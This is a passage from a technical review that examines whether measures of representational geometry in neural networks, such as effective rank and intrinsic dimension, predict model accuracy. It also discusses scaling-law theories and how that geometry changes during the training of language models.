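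Yadav's test on language models that generate text does not show whether dimensionality predicts accuracy, because it did not measure accuracy. Yadav ran 2,000 news items through 15 models with up to about 3 billion weights and found a correlation of 0.69 between compression and output dimension. Both are measures of geometry, and output dimension is part of the formula for compression, so some correlation is almost inevitable. Output dimension also did not consistently rise with model size, as might be expected of a measure of capability. OPT-125M, the smallest of the three OPT models, had the highest output dimension of all 15 (40.7), and GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, had the lowest (4.2).

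### Does the dimension affect accuracy?

Yadav also argues that geometry causes accuracy, based on two experiments with networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the first, Yadav added random noise to the activations just before the final classifier in three networks. The participation ratio rose and accuracy fell, and the two changes had a correlation of −0.94 across 21 measurements.

Noise obscures the differences between classes, which lowers accuracy, and adds variance in every direction, which raises the participation ratio. These two effects would produce the correlation even if the dimension had no influence on accuracy. Repeating the experiment on one network with four kinds of noise, as Yadav did, doesn't rule this out, because all four kinds have both effects. The correlation is also negative, whereas among the 52 classifiers the more accurate networks had a higher dimension.

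The sizes of the changes don't support the causal claim either. In ResNet18, noise raised the participation ratio from 9.8 to about 229, but accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. In DenseNet121, accuracy fell by 75.7 points, and that network alone probably accounts for much of the pooled correlation.

The second experiment comes closer to changing the dimension alone. Yadav kept only the main directions of the activations. In ResNet18, keeping 9 of 512 directions lowered the participation ratio from 9.8 to 8.1 and left accuracy almost unchanged, while keeping 8 lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Yadav describes the smaller dimension as an improvement in geometry that maintains accuracy, but if better geometry caused better accuracy, accuracy should have risen. A simpler interpretation is that the network needs 9 directions to separate 10 classes and makes little use of the others.

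There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the participation ratio could determine accuracy. Suppose a linear classifier uses the activations of the layer with eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1. Multiplying the activations along the first direction by 10 and dividing the classifier's weights for that direction by 10 leaves its outputs and accuracy unchanged. But the eigenvalues become 400, 2, 1 and 1, and the participation ratio falls from 2.91 to 1.02. Training does not set these scales arbitrarily, so the dimension may still correlate with accuracy in practice, but the correlation will depend on how developers trained the networks.

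### Intrinsic dimension in image models

This objection applies less to intrinsic dimension, because stretching a curve doesn't change its dimension. Mordacq and colleagues tested intrinsic dimension on 33 image models trained on images without class labels. Their measure, IdEst, uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of straight links that joins all the points. On a curve, adding points between the existing ones hardly changes the tree's length. On a surface, quadrupling the number of points doubles it. In *d* dimensions, the length grows as *n*^((*d* − 1)/*d*), where *n* is the number of points. They compute the tree for samples of increasing size, plot the logarithm of its length against the logarithm of *n*, and obtain *d* from the slope *s* as 1/(1 − *s*). A slope of 0.9 therefore means ten dimensions. The method gives the correct dimension for the evenly spaced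 helix.

To judge each model's quality, they trained a linear classifier on its activations, without changing the model itself, and recorded the classifier's accuracy. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension did better. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and accuracy was −0.74, compared with 0.49 for RankMe. They also report Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of models a measure puts in the right order. It was −0.55 for IdEst and 0.39 for RankMe, which means that IdEst orders just over three quarters of the pairs correctly and RankMe about 70 percent, compared with half by chance. The intrinsic dimension of a model's activations on ImageNet also predicted its accuracy on other image sets, such as photographs of plant and animal species.

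RankMe can't exceed the number of values in an activation, so a wider model can get a higher RankMe value without being any better. The largest DINOv3 model, with 7 billion weights, is a clear outlier for this reason, although its accuracy (88.4 percent) is close to that of a much smaller DINOv3 model (87.2 percent). IdEst also has exceptions, and models that learned from images with captions, such as CLIP, fit its trend worst.

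These correlations do not control for model size, which could plausibly affect both the measures and accuracy. The scores of four DINOv2 models rise with size, from 80.4 to 83.8, 85.7 and 86.2 percent. Mordacq and colleagues also ran a test that held size constant. They trained many versions of the same network with different settings, such as learning rates, and used each measure to pick one version without using any labels. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy, in percent, of the version each measure picked.

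| Training method | Worst and best version | Picked by IdEst | Picked by RankMe | Picked by spectral decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5, 69.1 | 65.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| DINO (small transformer) | 48.4, 69.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 58.6 |
| DINO (ResNet-50) | 57.9, 68.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 | 63.0 |
| I-JEPA | 49.0, 66.5 | 66.4 | 61.9 | 49.0 |

IdEst never picked a network more than 3.6 points below the best, whereas spectral decay picked the worst I-JEPA network. The spectral decay method assumes that the eigenvalues follow a power law, which isn't true when a network's activations collapse into a few directions. RankMe picked the best VICReg network, but it had an advantage there because VICReg's training objective directly rewards spreading the activations out.

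This is good evidence that intrinsic dimension tracks quality among otherwise similar networks. Computing IdEst is also fast, taking 13 minutes for the largest DINOv2 model, compared with 323 minutes for training a linear classifier. But the evidence concerns only accuracy at labeling photographs, which is much narrower than the range of things a language model can do.

### Language models trained under varied settings

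Among released models, it is hard to tell whether dimensionality is related to capability itself or only to the training choices of competent developers. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore trained 108 small models of their own, based on the design of the open language model OLMo. The models come in six sizes, from 4 million to 75 million weights (excluding the embeddings, which represent individual word pieces), with 18 training recipes for each size. The recipes differ in batch size (how many text sequences the model processes between updates to its weights), weight decay (how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero), learning rate and amount of training text (from 8 billion to 128 billion word pieces).

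Models with a higher effective rank in the unembedding matrix tended to have a lower loss, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Models with a higher effective rank in the final layer's activations tended to have a higher loss, and this correlation was about as strong. The table shows how both correlations changed under different controls.

| Control | Unembedding matrix | Final activations |
|---|---|---|
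| None | −0.70 | +0.77 |
| Model size and amount of text, linear | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Model size and amount of text, scaling law | −0.72 | +0.73 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Almost none of the relationship remains after controlling for all the training settings. The two controls for size and text give different results, probably because the scaling law fitted this deliberately varied collection of models badly and left much of the effect of size in place. Kulkarni and colleagues avoided this problem with a more direct test. They predicted the loss of models left out of the fit from size, compute and the amount of text, then added each effective rank to the predictors. Adding the rank of the unembedding matrix lowered the share of variance explained by 0.3 percentage points, and adding the rank of the activations raised it by 0.9. Neither measure therefore adds much to what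 evaluators already know.

The training settings help explain the original correlations. Larger batches consistently raised the rank of the unembedding matrix, perhaps because common words dominate the updates from small batches and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. But loss improved only up to a certain batch size and then got worse. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, yet the two smallest model sizes reached their lowest loss with weak decay. As a result, models with nearly the same loss could have very different ranks. Among the 28-million-weight models with a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 percent of its maximum.

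Loss predicted performance on unfamiliar text better than effective rank did. When Kulkarni and colleagues tested the models on computer code from a different collection, loss on text like the training data predicted loss on the code almost linearly. Effective rank had no consistent relation to loss on the code. They also tried other geometric measures, such as the average angle between the rows of the unembedding matrix. Only isotropy, or how evenly the rows are spread over different directions, kept a noticeable correlation with loss after all the controls (−0.28), and that correlation shrank to −0.16 on the code.

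The same experiments weaken an earlier claim that small models deteriorate because the rank of their unembedding matrix drops. In the Pythia family, small models get worse late in training, just as this rank drops. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a near copy of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model in which the attention step comes before the feedforward step instead of running in parallel with it. This copy neither deteriorated nor lost rank. Another version, trained on less text and in small batches, had a much lower rank but did not deteriorate either.

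The geometry of the representations did help somewhat to predict what happened to the models after training. When Kulkarni and colleagues stored the weights of the 4-million-weight models at lower precision, performance dropped most in the models with the lowest ranks, even if they had performed well before. The effective rank of the final activations also added 7 percentage points to the variance explained in loss after fine-tuning on Python code, though only 3 points after fine-tuning on mathematical web pages. These effects are modest, but training loss predicted performance after fine-tuning poorly, so an internal measure has more room to improve the prediction.

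The models are tiny by current standards, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Among the 75-million-weight models, the correlation between the unembedding rank and loss was still −0.48 after controlling for the other settings, compared with 0.02 among the 4-million-weight ones. Kulkarni and colleagues warn against strong conclusions because there were only 18 models of each size. They suspect that their recipes often gave the smallest models batches that were too large, which keeps the rank high while making the loss worse. If so, rank and loss could be more strongly related among large, well-trained models. But the rank would then mostly reflect how well a model was trained, which the loss also reflects.

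### Latent Performance Profiling

Chakraborty and colleagues instead take weak correlations as evidence against the benchmarks, which they think fail to capture a model's core behavior. Their framework, Latent Performance Profiling, includes effective rank and the participation ratio, and most of its correlations with benchmark scores were not statistically significant.

Eight models are too few to support that conclusion. With a sample that small, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.71 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Even if the true correlation were −0.7, the result would fall short of significance about half the time. All the observed correlations were negative, from about −0.75 to −0.32, so a larger study might have found that models with more compact activations tend to score higher. The benchmarks and the internal measures would then agree, and there would be no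 failure to explain.

The argument would also make an internal measure impossible to refute, because agreement with benchmarks would support the measure and disagreement would be blamed on the benchmarks. The measure therefore has to be tested against something else. Chakraborty and colleagues offer two tests of their own, with 100 items each. In one, the model gets an ambiguous phrase and then a hint, such as a muddy shore, which shows that "bank" means the side of a river. In the other, it has to continue a pattern of symbols such as DYDYDY. Models with a lower effective rank and participation ratio did better on the patterns.

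But these tests are benchmarks too, since they score the model's answers. They are much narrower than BIG-Bench Hard, and their designers built them to match the internal measures. A model's success at alternating two letters is no reason to doubt its low score on multi-step reasoning. Chakraborty and colleagues also name Mistral-7B as the best model on the pattern test in one passage and Qwen-7B in another, which makes the link to compact activations hard to check.

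### Why the sign differs between studies

An evaluator who uses dimension to estimate capability has to know whether a higher value is better. The table lists the main correlations before any controls. A positive number means that higher dimension goes with better performance, so the correlations with loss for the 108 small language models are shown with their signs reversed.

| Study | Models | Dimension | Correlation with performance |
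|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav | 52 image classifiers | Participation ratio, last layer | +0.50 |
| Yadav | 8 text encoders | Participation ratio, last layer | −0.96 |
| Mordacq and colleagues | 33 image models | Effective rank of activations | +0.49 |
| Mordacq and colleagues | 33 image models | Intrinsic dimension | −0.74 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 108 small language models | Effective rank of unembedding matrix | +0.70 |
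| Kulkarni and colleagues | 108 small language models | Effective rank of final activations | −0.77 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 8 language models | Effective rank and participation ratio | Between −0.75 and −0.32 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric. The two results from Mordacq and colleagues have opposite signs for the same models. As with the helix, a set of activations can be described with few coordinates and still extend in many directions. When Mordacq and colleagues tracked a DINO network during training, its intrinsic dimension fell while its effective rank rose. They suggest that a good representation compresses its inputs onto a low-dimensional surface and spreads that surface widely, so that the points on it stay apart.

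The number of classes in the task probably matters as well. A classifier can separate *K* classes neatly by giving each class its own point, with all the points equally far apart. This arrangement has a participation ratio of *K* − 1, which is 1 for positive and negative reviews, 2 for Yadav's three-class task and 999 for ImageNet. The best text encoders had dimensions of 1.27 and 1.89 on the first two tasks, close to these ideals, while the weakest had 4.43 and 5.21. Text encoders would therefore approach the ideal by losing dimensions, and ImageNet classifiers by gaining them.

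This explanation also fits 11 networks that Yadav trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, although Yadav does not offer it. Their dimensions were between 1.9 and 4.2, well below 9, and the more accurate networks tended to have higher values. The explanation fits the noise experiments less well, since less accurate versions of some of the same networks had dimensions near 10, perhaps because Yadav measured a different layer. The idea gives no clear target dimension for language models, since a model chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces, usually far more than the number of values in an activation.

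Results also depend on which part of the model researchers measure. Kulkarni and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the rank of the unembedding matrix to correlate with the rank of the activations, because training adjusts the matrix directly to reduce prediction errors, while the activations depend on all the earlier layers and on the inputs. Across the layers of 28 language models, *Geometry of Decision Making* found that intrinsic dimension was low early, high in the middle and low again at the end. Larger models peaked earlier and ended lower. Chakraborty and colleagues, who counted linear dimensions, found high values near both ends and low values in the middle. Both findings may be right, since the metrics differ. But researchers could easily rank a set of models differently depending on whether they measure a middle layer or the last one.

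The curves for Llama and Pythia models in *Geometry of Decision Making* have different shapes, which fits Kim's finding that model families differ. A relation that holds across a mixed sample may therefore disappear or reverse within one family.

Even the choice of input words can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026), Osman, Baroni and Macocco gave Qwen3-8B 10,000 texts that broke off at a noun and 10,000 that broke off at a preposition. The activations for nouns seemed to have a much higher intrinsic dimension, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 different words of each kind, with 400 texts per word, the activations for prepositions had the higher dimension.

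The reversal happens because activations for the same word cluster together. If the estimator compares only close neighbors, they all belong to one cluster, and the estimate measures how context changes the activation for a single word. More distant neighbors belong to several clusters, so the estimate then measures how words differ from one another. With *N* texts and neighborhoods of *k* points, the shift from the first case to the second begins at about *N*/*k* different words, which is 78 for 10,000 texts and neighborhoods of 128. Adding different words lowers the estimate up to that point and raises it beyond it.

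Comparing figures from separate studies is therefore risky. The prompts in *Geometry of Decision Making* are multiple-choice questions with a shared template, so they probably all end in the same word piece. The measured dimension would then describe how that word piece varies with its context. Yadav's news items end in different ways. Osman and colleagues also cite Schulte and Rügamer, who found that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of a representation.

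Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing geometry only between models with matched training settings, and only alongside ordinary tests. IdEst's success at choosing among versions of the same network fits that advice. Evaluators, however, usually have a new model from another developer and little information about how it was trained. If they measured a dimension of 20 in its last layer, they would not know whether that indicated high or low capability.

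## Theories that derive scaling laws from representational structure

An evaluator who finds that a model's representations have a dimension of 20 needs a theory to predict performance from that number. Several researchers have proposed theories that derive the scaling law for loss from the structure of a model's representations or of the text it learns from. If one of these theories is right, it explains why internal structure and loss are related, beyond the fact that competent developers tend to produce both compact activations and low loss.

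### Intrinsic dimension and the slope of the curve

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a network maps its inputs onto a surface, or manifold, of intrinsic dimension *d* and approximates the correct output at each point. A larger network can divide the surface into smaller pieces and approximate the correct output more closely. To see how fast the error shrinks, suppose the surface is a *d*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the network divides it into small cubes with sides of length *s*.

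1. Filling the large cube takes *s*^(−*d*) small ones. If the number of parameters *N* grows in proportion to the number of small cubes, *s* shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*).
2. Inside each small cube, the network approximates the output with a flat piece. (Networks made of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones alone, compute functions made of flat pieces.) The gap between a smooth curve and a straight line grows as the square of the distance covered, so the error in each cube is proportional to *s*².
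3. Squaring the error gives a loss proportional to *s*⁴. The loss that language models use behaves in the same way near its minimum.
4. Replacing *s* with *N*^(−1/*d*) gives a loss, above its floor, proportional to *N*^(−4/*d*).

On a two-dimensional surface, halving *s* takes 4 times as many parameters and reduces the loss to a sixteenth. In eight dimensions, the same improvement takes 256 times as many parameters.

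| Intrinsic dimension | Exponent (4/*d*) | Reduction in loss above the floor from ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 37% |
| 53 | 0.075 | 16% |
| 90 | 0.044 | 10% |

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on "teacher" networks with random weights and 2 to 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate each teacher, measured the exponent α of the power law relating the students' loss to their size, and estimated *d* from 12,000 activations in the students' last hidden layer. The theory predicts that 4/α equals *d*, and the two matched almost exactly. They also matched well for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, although the power laws were less clear on three other image sets.

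The match was much worse for language. An exponent of 0.076, from earlier work on language models, implies a dimension of about 53. In the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. Their estimator is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates beyond that, so the true dimension may be higher. When they took all the activations from a single passage of 1,024 word pieces, they measured about 7. The first attention layer had a dimension of 50 to 80, which would fit the predicted 53, but they did not count it because only the last layer contains everything the model uses to predict the next piece.

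The measured dimension can be higher than the loss curve implies without contradicting the theory, because 4/*d* is only a lower bound on the exponent. A network can sometimes split a task into independent parts, and the part with the highest dimension then determines the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan built such a task by adding the outputs of two teacher networks, one of dimension 3 and one of dimension 5. The student networks' activations had a dimension of about 8, but their loss fell as if it were about 5. The same effect could produce a mismatch in language models, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, since any measured dimension above 53 would be consistent with it.

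The exponent of 0.076 is doubtful because it comes from a fit that assumes loss has no floor, meaning that it would fall to zero in an infinitely large model. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. They include a floor when fitting data from Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, and get an exponent of 0.35. That exponent implies a dimension of about 11, so the measured 90 is about eight times the implied value instead of 1.7 times.

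Barkeshli and colleagues also found a scaling law in data with no obvious surface to approximate. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. The points are separate symbols, and neither the graph nor the walks contain any power laws. Loss still fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 1. When they trained similar networks on sequences in which each word piece depended only on the one before, with probabilities taken from real text, the exponent was 0.98. On real text it was about 0.5. The data clearly affect the exponent, but they don't have to lie on a smooth surface to do so.

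### Superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the limited width of a model, which is the number of values in each activation. A model may need to represent more than 50,000 word pieces, and many more abstract concepts, with at most a few thousand values, so it cannot give each of these features its own perpendicular direction. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that overlap.

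A plane has room for two perpendicular directions. Three directions can be 120 degrees apart at best, and the overlap (the dot product) of any two is then −0.5. If only the first feature is present, a readout along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. More generally, if a model stores *n* features as vectors of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

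(*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)).

This gives 1/4 for three directions in a plane, and approaches 1/*m* when there are far more features than dimensions. With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.001, and doubling the width halves it. If interference between features causes the loss, and that interference is proportional to the squared overlap, the loss should be inversely proportional to width.

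Liu and colleagues tested this reasoning on a small network that compresses a list of features into *m* numbers and then reconstructs the list. Some features occur more often than others. They changed the weight decay to control how many features the network stored.

With weak superposition, a network of width *m* stored roughly the *m* most frequent features and ignored the rest, so its loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^(−*a*), with *a* above 1, the loss falls as *m*^(−(*a* − 1)). With *a* = 1.2, doubling the width removes only 13 percent of the loss. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature, and doubling the width removed about half of the loss for a wide range of frequency distributions. Frequencies began to affect how fast the loss fell with width only when *a* exceeded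 about 1.5. For word pieces in real text, *a* is close to 1.

They then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated the rows of the unembedding matrix as feature directions and found that the mean squared overlap between them was roughly 1/*m*. Loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and the Chinchilla results imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are near the predicted value of 1.

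This agreement is closer than the manifold theory achieved for language, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that the mechanism in real models has not yet been established. Random directions in *m* dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/*m*, so the first result doesn't show that training arranged the models' directions in any special way. The second result doesn't separate the effects of width and depth, since the wider models in these families also tend to have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that losses from limited depth may shrink at a similar rate.

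When all the rows have length 1, their mean squared overlap (including each row's overlap with itself) is exactly 1 divided by their participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality computed here without first subtracting the average row. Among models of equal width, those with a higher participation ratio should therefore have less interference and, if the theory is right, a lower loss. Kulkarni and colleagues came close to testing this and found that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix did not improve their predictions of loss. But some of their models may have been poorly trained, so interference may not have been the main source of loss.

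Overlap alone also cannot determine the error, because the error depends on how the rest of the network reads the features. Suppose 50,000 independent, equally active features are spread as evenly as possible over 1,000 dimensions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, reading each feature along the direction that stores it produces 50 times as much squared error as the best linear readout of the same representation. A nonlinear readout can also remove some of the interference if few features are active at once.

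### Separating capacity, data and optimization

A model may have a high loss because it is too small, was trained on too little text or was not trained for long enough. All three can produce similar curves, but researchers can separate them in models simple enough to solve mathematically.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, study a model that predicts each word from the previous word alone. A complete table of predictions for a vocabulary of *V* words has *V*² entries. They limit the model's capacity by giving each word a fixed random vector of *m* numbers and training only the *m* × *V* weights that turn those vectors into predictions. They solve for the best possible weights, so incomplete training does not affect the result.

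The remaining excess error is the sum of a capacity term and a data term. When *m* is much smaller than *V*, the data term is roughly proportional to *V* divided by the number of word pairs in the training text. For OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with 2.1 billion words and a vocabulary of about 50,000, that ratio is only about 0.00002. More text cannot reduce the capacity term, which depends on *m* and on how unevenly words are distributed.

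If word frequencies decline with *a* greater than 1, the capacity term falls as *m*^(−(*a* − 1)), as with weak superposition. In the two collections that Enoch and Dohmatob used, *a* is about 0.94, close to the special case of *a* = 1, in which the term is proportional to log(*V*/*m*) while *m* is much smaller than *V*. In that case, with 50,000 words, increasing the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would lower the capacity error by 18 percent, whereas under strong superposition it would fall by half. The two results can differ because Enoch and Dohmatob's word vectors are random and their model is linear, while the network in Liu and colleagues' experiments learns its directions and uses ReLU units to suppress some interference. Enoch and Dohmatob's solution is exact for their model but may not apply to language models.

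To study training time, Kunstner and Bach had earlier solved a version with no limit on capacity. When *a* is greater than 1, the excess error falls as a power of the number of training steps, with exponent 1 − 1/*a*. So the limit that produced a power law cannot be identified from the power law alone.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where data is the limit. Its theory uses two properties of text. The correlation between word pieces falls with the distance *n* between them as *n*^(−β), and the gap between the uncertainty about the next piece and its floor shrinks as *n*^(−γ) when *n* earlier pieces are visible. In a training text of *P* pieces, random noise in the measured correlations is about *P*^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance of about *P*^(1/(2β)). If the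 model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss above the floor falls as *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the prediction was 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the loss curves of small transformers they trained on these texts, without fitting the theory to the losses. They needed trained models to estimate γ, because counting every possible context is infeasible, but different architectures gave consistent values. The experiments covered useful contexts of only a few tens of word pieces. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also derives scaling from properties of text, starting with the uneven frequencies of words. Neither derivation requires measuring how a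 particular model arranges its activations.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents of today's language models depend little on the text. They propose

*L* = *L*₀ + *c*₁/τ^(1/3) + *c*₂/*m* + *c*₃/ℓ,

where *L*₀ is the floor, τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, *m* is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. The first fraction represents incomplete training, the second interference from superposition, and the third the limited number of layers whose errors average out. When a developer divides compute optimally, the three account for one half, one third and one sixth of the loss above the floor. Doubling the width alone would then remove one sixth of that loss.

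The formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla results well, though Pythia's small range of models provides weaker evidence on width and depth. Since training text usually grows in proportion to training time, the formula implies a data exponent of about 1/3, roughly twice what Cagnetta and colleagues predict. Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right: text statistics may determine the slope early in training, while the one-third law applies once the model's predictions become confident. Published estimates from the Chinchilla data, 0.28 and 0.37, are closer to the higher figure.

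### From a curve to a single model

Even if one of these theories is correct, an evaluator may not be able to use it to rank two models. In the manifold theory, the dimension *d* determines how steeply loss falls, and models of different sizes from one family should share the same *d*. In Sharma and Kaplan's student networks, *d* rose by only about 10 percent from the smallest to the largest, while the loss fell greatly. An evaluator who measured only *d* could hardly tell a small model from a large one in the same family.

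Across model families, Sharma and Kaplan expect the best architectures to have the smallest dimension *d*, which fits Mordacq and colleagues' finding that image models with lower intrinsic dimension were more accurate. But the loss also depends on a constant that can't be inferred from the dimension. Suppose two families have dimensions of 40 and 50, which give exponents of 0.1 and 0.08. At a billion parameters, the second family has the lower loss above the floor if its constant is at least 34 percent smaller.

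Liu and Gore consider such constants the main thing left to explain, because they depend on architecture, data and training choices. Cagnetta and colleagues likewise expect architectures to share an exponent but to have constants that differ, perhaps substantially. For now, researchers estimate the constants by fitting the losses of many trained models. An evaluator who has those losses can already compare the models without looking at their activations.

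A second limitation is that these theories predict average loss, which can hide large differences in a specific skill. Suppose a skill matters for one word piece in 100,000, and learning it raises the probability of the right piece in those cases from 1 to 90 percent. The average loss falls by ln(90)/100,000, or about 0.000045, which is far too little to notice on a scaling curve. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in reasoning or in how well they respond to further training. If so, superposition would be a useful internal measure, but they did not test this.

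### Geometry derived from word statistics

Researchers might hope to recognize a specific skill from the shape of the relevant representations. In language models, the activations for the twelve months form a circle, those for historical years lie along a curve, and a linear probe can recover the latitude and longitude of cities. These patterns alone may not show that a model understands calendars or maps.

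Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They begin with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based only on such counts. Suppose that, after adjusting for how common each month is, the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. In a table of these values, each month's row is then the previous month's row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves. In the months' table, the strongest pair is a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle per year, so month *k* has the coordinates

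(cos(2π*k*/12), sin(2π*k*/12)).

The months lie on a circle in calendar order, with March at (0, 1), June at (−1, 0), September at (0, −1) and December at (1, 0). Faster waves add smaller variations in other dimensions. Years do not repeat, so by the same reasoning they lie on an open curve. A linear probe can combine the waves to recover a date or a location, and using more waves makes it more accurate. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

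The circle still appeared when they deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia counts. Many other words are seasonal ("ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August"), and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months.

A circle of months is therefore weak evidence of skill. Word embeddings contain the circle but can't work out which month comes five months after November. Two language models trained on similar text would probably both have the circle, even if only one could do this calculation. The circle may still help a model that can do the calculation, and Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use circular representations for this kind of arithmetic. But an evaluator would have to show that the model being tested uses its circle this way.

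Simple word embeddings could provide a baseline. If embeddings trained on similar text have the same geometry as a language model, we can infer little from that geometry about what the language model can do. Differences from the baseline are more promising as predictors of capability. For instance, "May" can be a month or a verb. When a prompt makes clear that it is the month, the model's representations of the months come closer to forming a circle in later layers than in earlier ones. Fixed word embeddings cannot use context this way. Karkada and colleagues do not test whether the size of this change predicts accuracy on any task.

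## How internal geometry changes as a model is trained

Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training. Checkpoints from one run share a design and training text, so comparing them avoids much of the confounding in comparisons between released models. Researchers can also see whether an internal measure changes before test scores do. But nearly everything drifts during training, and two quantities that drift over the same period will correlate even if neither affects the other.

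### Three phases in OLMo and Pythia

Training loss falls almost steadily during a run, but the dimensionality of the activations rises and falls. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fed 15,000 passages of web text to checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They took the last layer's activation at the end of each passage and computed the effective rank and the spectral decay exponent, which normally move in opposite directions.

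In the first phase, while the learning rate is still rising, effective rank collapses and the model produces repetitive text that ignores its context. In the second phase, effective rank grows two- to threefold. In the third, it falls again as variance concentrates in fewer directions. OLMo-2 7B went through some further expansion and compression late in training.

To find out what the Pythia models learned in each phase, Li and colleagues compared them with a simple lookup model that finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this stretch was five word pieces or fewer in 89 percent of cases. The correlation between the Pythia models' probabilities and the lookup model's rose during expansion, peaked near its end and then leveled off or dipped slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA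 stayed low until about that point and then rose sharply during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, rose in both phases. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases during expansion and how to use longer contexts during compression.

Across the checkpoints of each run, higher SciQ accuracy went with lower effective rank, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89 in six models. But accuracy also rose while effective rank was growing, so the correlation was positive in that part of the run. The same effective rank occurs at least twice, once as the rank rises and once as it falls, and the model is more capable the second time. An evaluator with a single checkpoint could not tell from its effective rank whether it came from the rise or the fall. Even someone watching the whole run would recognize the peak only after the rank had fallen for a while.

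The phases may also have little to do with particular skills. Li and colleagues reproduced them in a tiny linear model that sorts inputs into classes, where some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. The model separates the common classes first, and its effective rank grows. When it starts to separate the rare ones, it has no unused directions left. Gradient descent changes each direction in proportion to its current size, so most of the new information goes into the largest directions and the rank falls. If the classes are equally common or the model has enough dimensions, the rank never falls. Because this model learns no facts, compression in a language model could come from uneven word frequencies, whatever else the model is learning at the time. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

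### Directions with little variance can carry the skill

Li and colleagues also removed directions from the activations and measured accuracy on SciQ again. The table shows the results in percent. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25 percent.

| Directions kept | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.8 | 89.6 | 97.0 |
| All except the 10 with most variance | 84.9 | 89.3 | 96.6 |
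| All except the 50 with most variance | 83.5 | 90.6 | 97.0 |
| Only the 10 with most variance | 22.5 | 20.2 | 15.5 |
| Only the 50 with most variance | 31.8 | 32.7 | 30.8 |

OLMo-2 7B hardly needed its ten largest directions, and with only those ten it did worse than guessing.

A skill can depend on a direction with little variance, because variance measures how much activations differ between inputs, not how much the answer depends on that difference. Suppose a layer's activations vary along one direction with a standard deviation of 10, depending on whether a passage is formal or informal, and along a second with a standard deviation of 0.1, depending on which answer is correct. The first direction has 99.99 percent of the variance. But if the next set of weights multiplies the first by zero and the second by a large number, removing the first has no effect, while removing the second destroys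 the skill. A high-variance direction can also affect the output without changing the model's choice, if it raises the score of every possible answer equally.

Li and colleagues take the ablation as support for measures that use the whole spectrum, such as effective rank, instead of only the largest directions. But in the two-direction example, removing the useful direction lowers the effective rank only from 1.001 to 1.

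### Opposite effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

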